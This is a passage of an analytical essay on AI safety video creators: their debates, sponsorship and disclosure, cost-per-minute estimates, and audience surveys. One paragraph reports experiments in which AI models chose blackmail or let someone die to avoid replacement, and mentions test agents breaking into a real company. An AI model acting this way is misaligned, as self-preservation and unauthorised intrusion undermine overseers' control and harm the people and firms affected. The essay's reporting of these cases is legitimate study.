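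Shapira also defended putting probabilities on events like human extinction by pointing to prediction markets, where events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Anyone can check this for elections and football matches, because there are thousands of them. Human extinction could happen only once, so no such record can show whether 50% is a good estimate. Shapira can still use 50% to express how unsure he is, but the markets' accuracy isn't evidence that his estimate is accurate.

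### Andrea Miotti on a channel that exposes bad science

In the video *Superintelligent AI*, Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, answers objections from a host he calls Dave. The host says he exposes "anti-science narratives", which fits Dave Farina of the YouTube channel *Professor Dave Explains*. The conversation probably dates from spring 2026, since Miotti treats Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced that April, as recent news.

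The host normally tells his viewers that flat-Earthers and opponents of vaccines are wrong. He says AI risk is different because both sides are predicting a very uncertain future, and he isn't sure of his precise position. Followers used to his certainty may well find this uncertainty more persuasive than another confident verdict. He was still a friendly host, having made a video about AI and extinction in summer 2025 that ended by sending viewers to ControlAI. He reports that many viewers shared his concern but a "vocal minority" could not be convinced, and he took his questions for Miotti from their objections.

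When asked what sceptics usually say, Miotti named three positions: that AI will never become superintelligent, that banning superintelligence is the wrong priority, and that superintelligence would be harmless. He said he almost never hears the third. Berlinski's readers raised two versions of it in an hour and a half, so an advocate who prepares only for the first two positions will have little to say to people like them.

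He handled the first objection well. He granted that people who call AI "fancy autocomplete" had a point about early language models, which learned only from text. Companies now train AI on video and much else, and train it to pursue long tasks without supervision. An objector can accept this answer without admitting that it was foolish to raise the objection.

The host then brought up experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail, or let somebody die, to avoid being replaced. Some of his viewers had said that such contrived situations would never arise. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives details that support them. In Anthropic's best-known test, a model chose blackmail 96% of the time, but only after the researchers had removed every legitimate alternative. In ordinary conditions the rate was zero. Creators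 have a strong incentive to leave this out. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel *Species*, told an audience in Berkeley that his video on the experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and that it then reached 10 million views.

Miotti replied that trusting real life to be safer is a "dangerous gamble", because today's systems are the weakest there will ever be. His reply leaves open how often such behaviour would occur outside a test. He would have had a better answer a few months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that began inside a test broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

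Miotti's answer about the off switch was more practical than Russell's, which assumes a superintelligence that has already planned around the switch. Miotti said that AI companies often rent their data centres, and that neither their chief executives nor the US government has a button that stops everything. Building one would be a big improvement, though not a complete solution. This reply works even for people who don't believe in superintelligence, because it is about equipment that nobody has installed.

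The host, who admits that he knows little about technology, said he couldn't see how an AI's concern for its own survival could indicate anything but sentience. Miotti answered, correctly, that the danger depends on what AI can do and not on whether it is conscious. But he didn't correct the host's mistake by bringing up instrumental convergence, which requires no feelings. A viewer who is sure that computers feel nothing could therefore conclude that the whole worry rests on a confusion. A better-informed critic would probably have forced Miotti to explain this.

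The host said he found it hard to counter the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Miotti agreed that they exaggerate their technology, but said that anyone who takes extinction seriously will want to stop them from building superintelligence, which would wreck their valuations. He added that if Apple started a nuclear weapons programme, nobody would call it a stunt to sell iPhones. The comparison assumes what the sceptic disputes, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and can't be inspected as Apple's warheads could be. Miotti's point about valuations also fails against a subtler version of the charge, in which the companies want licensing rules that they can afford and small competitors can't.

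In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a better reply to both versions. He points out that the heads of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, some of them before the industry existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or higher. These facts make it very unlikely that the companies invented the warnings to sell software, though they don't show that the warnings are right.

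### What hostile viewers wrote

A web search for reactions to appearances like these finds mostly angry ones. They come from people who cared enough to write, so they aren't evidence of how common the anger is among viewers, but they show what some sceptics say after hearing the argument on a channel they follow.

Under the Desk News, a newsletter that is not usually about AI, ran a piece featuring Nate Soares. One reader commented that the movement was "well funded" and that its members were "doomsayers and shills". The reader thought its real aims were to shut down open-source AI and distract people from energy use and exploited labour. Another reader, wanting to check they had understood, asked whether Soares was just a front.

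On the personal blog fromjason.xyz, the writer complains that Hank Green promoted Yudkowsky's book in an hour-long video and then made another that repeated what technology bosses tell Congress. A forum user called corbin praised a video attacking Green's SciShow and other science channels. A poor reply from another YouTuber, *Siliconversations*, then prompted corbin's "digging for a few minutes into their backers", which led to ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk.

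These writers used the funding to attack the people who worry about AI risk, so they did not need to say which step of the argument was wrong. Politicians and companies make the same attack. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". Johnston (2026) replies in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders are spreading the charge for their own purposes, though he grants that many well-funded groups are trying to bring AI risk to the public's attention. Both can be true, and viewers will trust a channel less if they learn about its funding from an opponent than if the host tells them.

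### Sabine Hossenfelder's offer

Hossenfelder is a German physicist who judges other people's scientific claims on her YouTube channel. On 5 September 2026 she published a video saying that someone had offered her money to tell viewers that AI will kill them. According to Huxiu, a lobbying organisation that wouldn't reveal its funder offered her a high fee and a finished script. The script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look, and she could change little of it. She refused. She also said that people pay for optimistic videos about AI too, and that most such deals stay secret.

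A physicist's blog post, 4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), describes the approach more kindly, as one of the grants that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their giving, offer for educational videos about AI. The difference matters because a grant to teach a subject is much easier to defend than a fee for reading somebody else's script. Neither account names the organisation, so there is no reply from it to compare with Hossenfelder's version. Worrall's *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (2026) reported the story the next day on *Watts Up With That?*, a blog whose readers already distrust mainstream climate science.

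The blog post also contains the best defence of such payments. Foundations and government departments paid for *Sesame Street*, and nobody minded, because its makers were teaching things already known. Some YouTubers do the same and can reasonably accept similar funding. But people follow Hossenfelder for her own assessment, so a funder who influences it undermines their reason for following her.

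This distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit AI risk well, because experts disagree enormously about P(doom) and nobody disputes the alphabet. A grant could fairly pay for a lesson on what instrumental convergence means or how developers train a language model. But a creator who tells viewers how worried to be is offering a judgement, and the comparison with *Sesame Street* no longer helps.

### What sponsorship buys and what disclosure repairs

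The main argument for paying creators is reach. Miotti told The Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get much of their information from creators. Good videos are expensive, and a creator who covers romance novels or careers has little reason to risk an unfamiliar subject without support. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and work, was one of about a dozen people on the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for such creators. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them from the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

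The payer's influence over the content varies widely. The Frame Fellowship requires 60% of a creator's output during the eight weeks to be about AI's effects on society, which can include jobs as well as extinction. ControlAI was more involved in its partnership with Rational Animations, the channel that Miles narrates. Miotti worked on the script with one of the channel's writers, and ControlAI gave "extensive feedback" over several rounds. The offer that Hossenfelder described gave the creator control over only the performance.

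A good disclosure lets viewers know which of these they are watching, as Rational Animations did in its account of the partnership, but a bare label doesn't. In April 2026 the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers, in a post marked as an advertisement, that America needed to invest in its own AI. Her followers could tell that somebody had paid for the post, but not who had paid or what the payer wanted. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* reports that the money came from Build American AI, a group tied to a $100 million political fund with backers from the AI industry.

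Even full disclosure can't make a paid endorsement worth as much as a free one. Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that the case for AI risk is sound or unsound. An unpaid host who looks into it will endorse it 80% of the time if it is sound and 20% if it isn't, so his endorsement should raise the viewer's confidence from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

Hosts are less selective about the arguments they endorse when they are paid. If a paid host endorses a sound argument 90% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time, his endorsement should raise a viewer's confidence in the argument from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. Disclosing the payment lets the viewer account for this, but it doesn't make the endorsement stronger evidence.

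Undisclosed payments also hurt hosts who weren't paid. If half of all hosts are paid and viewers can't tell which, any endorsement is worth 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.4) = 68%, and an unpaid host loses 12 points because other hosts don't disclose their payments. Hossenfelder's story does this kind of damage to everyone who talks about AI risk on YouTube. The host of Miotti's interview mentions no payment in it, but a viewer who has heard Hossenfelder's story may wonder whether there was one.

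Sponsorship doesn't make a video's arguments any better or worse, so a viewer who can assess them may ignore the money. But most viewers can't check a claim about how AI models behave, so they rely on the host, who may not believe it. Green, whose SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI got 1.8 million views, told The Inquirer that he takes a range of views on AI seriously and leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

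## What viewing figures show about the audience

In a view count like the one for Green's episode, a fan who watches to the end is counted the same as a doubter who leaves after a minute. Funders would like to know more before they pay for a video. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated how much useful viewing each creator produces per dollar in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They had practical reasons to want the answer, since Chen works at Manifund, which raises money for AI safety videos among other projects, and Abramovitch gives out grants through it.

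### Viewer minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen count viewer minutes. One person watching one minute of video is one viewer minute. They then adjust the total for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a random sample of the world's population, 0 for someone who will die as soon as the video ends, and perhaps a billion for an audience of only the American president. Qf, or fidelity, measures how well the video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average Miles video scores 1, and a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of a Miles video. Qm measures how closely the message matches the values of the person doing the calculation, from 1 for exactly what that person wants viewers to hear to −1 for the opposite. Dividing the total by the cost gives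 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Miles had not provided his viewing figures, so his total of about 31.6 million viewer minutes is an estimate. It is based on the views and length of each of his videos and assumes that people watch 33% of a video on average. Public records showed that one fund had given him about $300,000 over three years. The cost estimate assumes the same $100,000 for each of his ten or so years on YouTube, or $1 million in total. This works out to about 32 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any adjustment for quality.

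The figures for other channels vary in how much guesswork they contain.

| Channel | Cost | Where the figures came from |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | $1 million | Estimates throughout |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Channel confirmed the cost; viewing estimated |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | $750,000, less $500,000 of income | Host supplied viewing data; value of his time estimated |
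| *Species* | $200,000 | Creator supplied both |
| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video | Channel supplied both |

The costs include unpaid work, valued at roughly what the creator could have earned elsewhere. For example, half of the $200,000 for *Species* is the estimated value of a year of Drew Spartz's time.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that a dollar buys 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes from a good channel. They calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8. These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage, because only the channels' minutes are adjusted for quality. Without the quality weights, Miles gets 32 minutes per dollar, only four times what advertising buys. That is still a good result, particularly since an advertiser would also have to pay for the video to be made.

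### Why Miles's viewers count for 12

Michaël Trazzi, who runs the YouTube channel *The Inside View* and posts AI safety clips on TikTok, commented on the estimate, reporting that Miles's audience had a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' only 4. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition. If his message also scores 1, a dollar spent on him buys 32 × 12, or about 380 quality-adjusted minutes, which is above the range for a good channel. With an audience weight of 4, the figure would be about 126, below that range.

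The weight has less effect on Rational Animations' ranking. Abramovitch replied that the channel ranked eighth before and after the adjustments, because it had spent more than all the other channels combined. But the case for giving it a third of Miles's weight is weak, and giving it the same weight as Miles, 12, would triple its score.

Abramovitch chose the 12 after asking about 50 people, over three days, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. He asked anyone who seemed friendly at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and at a local social evening, and messaged four acquaintances who work in AI safety. Everybody named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch admitted that his sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety, but he thought that 12 was, if anything, too low. Many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile,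 and young people who watch computer science videos for fun are the kind who might become researchers.

Trazzi objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who appear on camera. He also pointed out that even if every promising recruit watches Miles, it doesn't follow that most of his viewers are promising recruits. Suppose 2,000 future researchers all watch him, along with 498,000 other people. A survey of the researchers would find that 100% know his work, but they would make up only 0.4% of his audience.

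The weight measures how useful viewers could be to AI safety, which a funder of the field can reasonably care about, but it doesn't show whether sceptics watch. A student who already worries about AI and wants a career in the field would count for far more than a retired engineer who thinks the subject is nonsense, even though only the engineer dismisses the risk.

Somebody who wanted to measure persuasion would need a different sum:

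sceptics persuaded per dollar = viewers × s × p ÷ cost

The number of minds a video changes depends on how many of its viewers were sceptical when they clicked and what share of those sceptics it persuades. A video with 100,000 viewers, 5% of them sceptical, changes 500 minds if it persuades one sceptic in ten. A video with 20,000 viewers, half of them sceptical, changes 1,000 at the same rate. YouTube doesn't report the share of viewers who were sceptical or the share of sceptics persuaded, and neither Abramovitch nor Chen tried to estimate them.

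### Wrong data, long podcasts and promoted views

Trazzi had a stake in the ranking because his channels did badly in it, but he backed his complaints with data. The estimate put his TikTok clips at 18 viewer minutes per dollar. His analytics showed 4.15 million minutes, which comes to 160 per dollar at the $26,000 cost that Abramovitch insisted on. Abramovitch said he had asked Trazzi for minutes but received views, so he multiplied the views by the length of an average TikTok.

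Even a ninefold correction may not help Trazzi much, because Abramovitch gave the clips a total quality weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 minutes to 16. Trazzi gave them a weight of about 1, which leaves the 160 minutes roughly unchanged. The two could therefore agree on every fact and still differ about tenfold on the clips' value.

The estimate also mistakenly credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views. That was the total for the institute's whole channel, and about 12 million of those views came from three videos about killer drones and nuclear war. Trazzi put the podcast's own total at about 1 million. Abramovitch conceded that the podcast's entry involved the most guesswork.

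The assumption that people watch 33% of a video is reasonable for a short explainer but much too high for a podcast. Trazzi said people watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. Similarly, people watched an average of 13.5 minutes, or about 15%, of a *Doom Debates* episode in August 2024, according to Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, a fundraising page where Shapira also answers questions. Abramovitch had started to work out separate percentages for different lengths, but stopped when creators began sending him real data. That was sensible, but it meant the ranking mixed measured figures for some channels with generous guesses for others.

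Promoted views make this worse. Some podcasts pay YouTube to show their episodes as advertisements, and Trazzi suggested spotting them by their ratio of likes to views. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he considered 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people found by themselves. Abramovitch answered that the costs already include the advertising. That works if the viewing time comes from the creator's own data, but not if it was estimated from views. Abramovitch and Chen say that a promoted view costs about 3 cents and lasts about 15 seconds. For an hour-long podcast, the 33% assumption would count each of those views as 20 minutes, 80 times the actual viewing time.

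Another commenter doubted that viewers reached through advertisements are as good as those who choose to watch. Showing the video to people who did not choose it is useful for reaching sceptics, though many of these people will probably skip it.

Creators also wanted credit for future growth. Shapira argued that the value of his show should include the chance that it becomes a major influence on the AI debate. Abramovitch refused to count this because creators' hopes for their own channels would be a biased source, but he agreed that funders should look at growth rates.

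### Counting actions instead of minutes

In this sum, the hundredth minute someone watches is worth as much as the first. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought the value of each extra minute falls steeply. Abramovitch said it falls too gently to matter much, and asked when anybody had ever acted on a video of a minute or less. Dickens is probably closer to the truth for videos that answer dismissals. A sceptic who has never heard a reply to "just turn it off" can hear one in three minutes, and another hour of the same host may add little.

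Abramovitch's question suggests that he really values action, such as changing careers or writing to a politician. Michaël Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed measuring that directly by multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His best example is a *Siliconversations* video about how quickly viewers could email their political representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5% or more. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it produced far fewer emails. *Siliconversations* had devoted its whole video to the request.

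Trazzi added two more weights, one for work that fills a gap and one for original ideas. He also thought it fairer to compare podcasts with podcasts and clips with clips, because a clip may introduce someone to the subject and a podcast may later persuade them to act. He warned against adding channels' audiences together. In his experience, people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, so five creators who each get 100,000 views for videos on the same idea may have reached far fewer than 500,000 people.

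Actions are better evidence of engagement than minutes watched, but sceptics are even harder to detect from them. The people most likely to email a politician about AI are those who were worried before they clicked. A viewer whose P(doom) rises from 1% to 10% has changed his mind considerably but may still not email anyone. Ranking videos by the emails they prompt would reward creators for rousing their supporters, which is useful to a campaign but different from answering doubts.

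### AI in Context's two hits

AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Its first long video, released in 2025, retells *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about companies racing to build superintelligence. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By late December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. The second long video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours.

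Including staff time, the first video cost about $160,000, more than the $126,000 in Abramovitch and Chen's estimate. It still got about 525 viewer minutes per dollar, compared with 32 for Miles. Comparing one hit with a whole career is a little unfair, but it shows how much depends on the weights. Abramovitch gave AI in Context a fidelity of 0.5. If its audience and message are each weighted at 1, it gets about 260 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Miles scores higher than that with an audience weight of 12, but much lower with a weight of 4.

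The team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards. It guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At 11 cents per hour of viewing, the equivalent of an hour of reading therefore cost between 33 cents and $33.

Some signs suggest that the *AI 2027* video reached people who didn't already follow the subject. 80,000 Hours announced it in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, and as the audience spread beyond those readers, a larger share of the people YouTube offered the video to clicked on it. But YouTube tries to show videos to people who will click on them, so the new viewers may have been just as interested in AI as the newsletter's readers.

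Some sceptics watched at least part of the video. Commenters complained that it was alarmist and that language models are only "prediction tools" that can't become superintelligent, which is one of the standard dismissals. The video didn't set out to answer these objections, so a sceptic could watch all of it and still have the same ones. The team thinks it succeeded because it told a story and looked like a film, and the critic Matt Reardon complained that it didn't make an argument.

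### The size of the Miles and Doom Debates audiences

Miles's audience is much larger than Shapira's. In August 2024, Shapira roughly estimated that Miles got 250,000 views per video. Shapira's *Doom Debates*, then two months old, averaged 1,400 views per episode. By mid-2025 its average had risen to about 5,000, a fiftieth of his estimate for Miles, although Shapira publishes far more often. If Miles's 2020 video on ten dismissals roughly matched that estimate, it reached more people than dozens of *Doom Debates* episodes combined.

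*Doom Debates* had 640 subscribers in August 2024, and Shapira hoped for 10,000 by the end of that year. In his interview with Miles, published in August 2025, Shapira said the show had about 8,200. The transcript of his February 2026 talk to video makers gives the number as 150,000, but he may well have said 15,000. The larger number is very hard to believe because he said in the same talk that the show earned only $400 a month from advertising and that each video got about 2,000 hours of viewing.

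By September 2026, the show was getting more than 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month. The YouTube viewing comes to 20,000 × 60 × 12 = 14.4 million minutes a year. Production costs $150,000 a year, so that is 96 minutes per dollar. Shapira takes no pay, so Abramovitch would add something for Shapira's time. Adding $100,000 a year lowers the figure to about 58, still well above the 32 for Miles. But Shapira says donations help pay for YouTube advertisements, so some of the viewing may come from promoted episodes.

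Twenty thousand hours of viewing a month could come from audiences of very different sizes. If everybody watched 13 and a half minutes of one episode, as the average viewer did in 2024, the show would reach about 89,000 people. If every viewer were a fan who watched eight 90-minute episodes to the end, it would reach fewer than 1,700. The actual number must be somewhere between the two. If most viewers were devoted fans, the show would have little chance of reaching sceptics.

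The evidence that reaction episodes draw larger audiences than debates is weak. Most of the episodes behind the average of 1,400 views in August 2024 were reactions. The average had more than tripled by mid-2025, but the whole channel was growing, so the rise can't be attributed to a change of format. Shapira says his most popular episodes include interviews and debates that he uses to spread an idea from somebody such as a researcher at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. These guests mostly share his fears. A well-known guest also attracts viewers whatever the format, so a fair test would compare a reaction to a critic with a debate against the same critic, released at about the same time.

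Shapira makes reaction episodes anyway because they are quick to produce and he can prepare better explanations than he can come up with during a debate. He regards them as a stopgap, and told Trazzi that the more guests agree to debate, the more he can drop the reaction episodes.

### What likes, comments and new subscribers reveal

An average *Doom Debates* episode in August 2024 had 1,400 views, 70 likes and 83 comments. That is about 6 comments per 100 views, compared with 0.4 for the *AI 2027* video. By Trazzi's test, the 5% ratio of likes to views suggests that people were finding the episodes without advertising. Shapira took the comments as a sign that the audience was enthusiastic, and he was probably right, since most were friendly. In his 2026 talk he said that a typical video gets a couple of insulting comments and fifty nice ones.

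However, the comments come from people who stayed. Shapira told the same audience that more than half of viewers leave in the first minute. A sceptic who hears the word "doom", decides the show is silly and closes the tab only slightly lowers the average watch time, and a worried viewer who gets bored has the same effect. Likes don't show what viewers believe either. They made up 97.3% of the ratings on the *AI 2027* video, but a viewer can like how a video looks and still reject its forecast.

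Demographic figures show which people a channel misses. Shapira said that 96% of *Doom Debates* viewers were men and that 80% of the audience came from the United States, Britain and Canada. The channel therefore can't be answering many women's doubts. The figures don't show what the men thought about AI risk before they watched.

Donations show how strongly some viewers feel. Doom Debates had received more than $250,000 from viewers by September 2026, including $200,000 from one person. Donations from very few committed supporters can evidently keep a show running, so its survival is no evidence that it reaches anyone else.

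When Shapira answered David Shapiro's videos in August 2024, Shapiro had about 200 times as many subscribers, and Shapira said that some of them had been coming over to *Doom Debates*. This is the best evidence that reaction episodes can reach a critic's followers. YouTube can show creators which videos led people to their channels, so Shapira could check how many came from Shapiro's videos.

But people who follow a critic of AI risk arguments don't necessarily agree with him. Shapira says that many of his listeners "hate-watch" the same podcasts that used to annoy him, and that they write to say they hoped he would review a particular episode. They can now "love-watch" *Doom Debates* instead. Shapira's subscriber figures don't show whether a new subscriber is an admirer of Shapiro who changed his mind or someone who had already disagreed with Shapiro for months. The requests suggest that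 a good part of the audience for reaction episodes wanted to hear a critic answered because they already disagreed with him.

In 2024, Trazzi suggested that Shapira ask viewers how far their opinions had shifted. Shapira promised to run surveys and to count how many people joined PauseAI's online community through the show. His September 2026 appeal to donors gives watch hours, downloads and donations, but no survey results and no count of people who joined.

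## Surveys taken before and after people heard the arguments

Safety creators rarely publish surveys that measure changes in opinion, and the most detailed one was taken at a lecture. Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his audience answered the same anonymous questions before and afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

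### An evening at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human data and may therefore be better at interpreting what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. A recording is on YouTube, but the survey covers only people who attended the live event.

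The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two. Twenty-nine of the 89 moved to a higher range, 6 to a lower one, and 54 chose the same range both times. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

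Kestin and Soares give more prominence to the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. The middle answer ranges are each 20 points wide, so the median can only stay the same or jump, which makes the effect look far bigger. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people.

Chance is unlikely to explain why 29 people's estimates rose and only 6 fell. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more likely if estimates rise as often as they did here than if rises and falls are equally likely. But the result would be the same whether the 29 people were persuaded or just being polite. Kestin and Soares also report that people grew more confident in their estimates, especially those whose estimates rose, and they take this as a sign that beliefs really changed. This is weak evidence, because a fluent speaker can make an audience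 more confident whether or not he is right.

The 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have skewed the results. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the talk was less persuasive than the results suggest. If all 40 had stayed and kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

### Newcomers are not sceptics

The talk had much more effect on people who knew little about the subject.

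| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing and moved up. Among those who had heard a little, 60% moved up and nobody moved down, whereas none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have benefited more from the counterarguments, but admit that two people are very little evidence.

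Part of the pattern may come from the timing of one question. Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had known before it, and people who have just learned a lot may decide that they used to know very little. If so, people who changed their minds would be more likely to describe themselves as newcomers.

The people at Harvard who were new to the arguments arrived about as worried as everyone else, so the talk mostly increased concern among people who were already worried. Its stronger effect on newcomers is not evidence that it would persuade sceptics, who may know the arguments well and still reject the conclusion.

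Hardly anyone in the audience was a sceptic. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates. The number who did not agree fell from about six before the talk to about four afterwards, a change too small to show anything about sceptics.

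People's first estimates did not significantly predict whose estimates moved, so those who started lower don't seem to have resisted the talk more than the rest. That is more encouraging for creators who want to reach doubters, although these doubters had chosen to attend and so were unusually curious.

Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and Kestin the effect of a conversation he had led. Both had reason to hope for a rise, and they chose which results to emphasise. But they published the falls as well as the rises and listed many of the study's weaknesses themselves, so their interest in the result is no reason to doubt the counts. A bigger problem is that people answered the second survey just after listening to Soares, when some may have felt they ought to sound worried. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again later.

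The results are also a poor guide to how a video of the same talk would affect viewers. Few people walk out of a lecture, but Shapira says more than half of his viewers leave in the first minute. Anyone who left that early would miss all of Kestin's half-hour of counterarguments.

### The Munk Debate

An earlier event had a more sceptical audience and included sceptics among the speakers. In June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said the debate could change their minds.

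Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the voting system then broke down and the audience had to send in its second vote by email. Nobody outside Munk Debates knows how many people voted by email. The first result was 61% in favour, later corrected to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

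Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes can't show that. They give only the net change, and people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If one person in ten on each side had switched, support would have gone from 67% to

0.9 × 67% + 0.1 × 33% = 63.6%,

which rounds to the official 64%. In that case a tenth of the audience changed their minds, three times what the organisers announced, and neither team was more persuasive than the other. The side that starts with more supporters simply has more to lose.

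A yes-or-no vote also misses smaller changes. Someone who arrived thinking the threat was negligible and left thinking it was worth studying might vote no both times, but the Harvard survey could have detected the change.

Von Wendt, who called himself heavily biased towards the worried side, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He thinks Mitchell benefited from making remarks anyone can follow, such as that people have always been afraid of technology, while the replies depend on ideas new to most of the audience. He concluded that advocates should answer such remarks directly, as Miles does in his 2020 video. The vote can't confirm his explanation because it didn't record anyone's reasons.

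One commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because the sceptics had told him only things he already knew and agreed with. Sceptics who watch a good debate may learn more from their opponents than from their own side. This is only one person's report, but the vote totals don't show how many others moved for similar reasons.

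### Researchers who had not asked to hear about AI risk

The audiences at Harvard and the Munk Debate had chosen to hear about AI risk. In early 2022, to reach people who had not, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, emailed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and did not mention risk in the invitation (Gates, 2022). In video calls of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked what they thought of two claims: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. When the researchers objected, Gates often argued back.

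The researchers were split on both claims. Gates later asked people at an online Stanford seminar about the same two claims, and most typed that they agreed. "I think you were more agreeable than my sample on the whole," Gates told them. The audience had heard the case for AI risk first, but they had also chosen to attend. A creator who tests a video on his own subscribers can expect a similarly favorable response.

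Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*, analysed 97 of the conversations. Five or six months afterwards, 51% of the researchers said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 58 who were asked whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, 24 (41%) said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 researchers did, the share across all 97 would be 25%.

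A researcher who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs could have become surer that the worry was silly, which is the opposite of what Gates wanted. More specific evidence comes from the 30 researchers who said at some point that AGI would never happen. Nine of them also gave a date for it. Gates and Shermohammed checked four of the nine cases and found that the date came later in the conversation, so those four researchers may have been giving up a dismissal. But four of the nine dates were more than 200 years away, and someone who thinks AGI will take that long still has a reason not to worry.

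These conversations took place before ChatGPT existed, so the opinions in them are out of date, but the method is still useful. Gates talked to people who had not volunteered to discuss AI risk, then asked for their opinions again months later. In a video, a creator can't respond to each viewer's particular objection as Gates could in conversation.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, had 28 machine-learning researchers rate several introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. The researchers preferred blog posts by machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a piece by another researcher, Sam Bowman, and a video of Gates's talk. A piece by Russell did less well. The researchers often complained about philosophical arguments, speculation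 and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted empirical evidence.

Researchers rated Steinhardt's posts highest, but the posts may be a poor model for safety creators. Commenters pointed out that they spend little time on AI risk, so researchers may have liked them for leaving out the part researchers disagree with. The high score for Gates's talk is also slightly suspect, because the raters knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them.

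### Paid viewers

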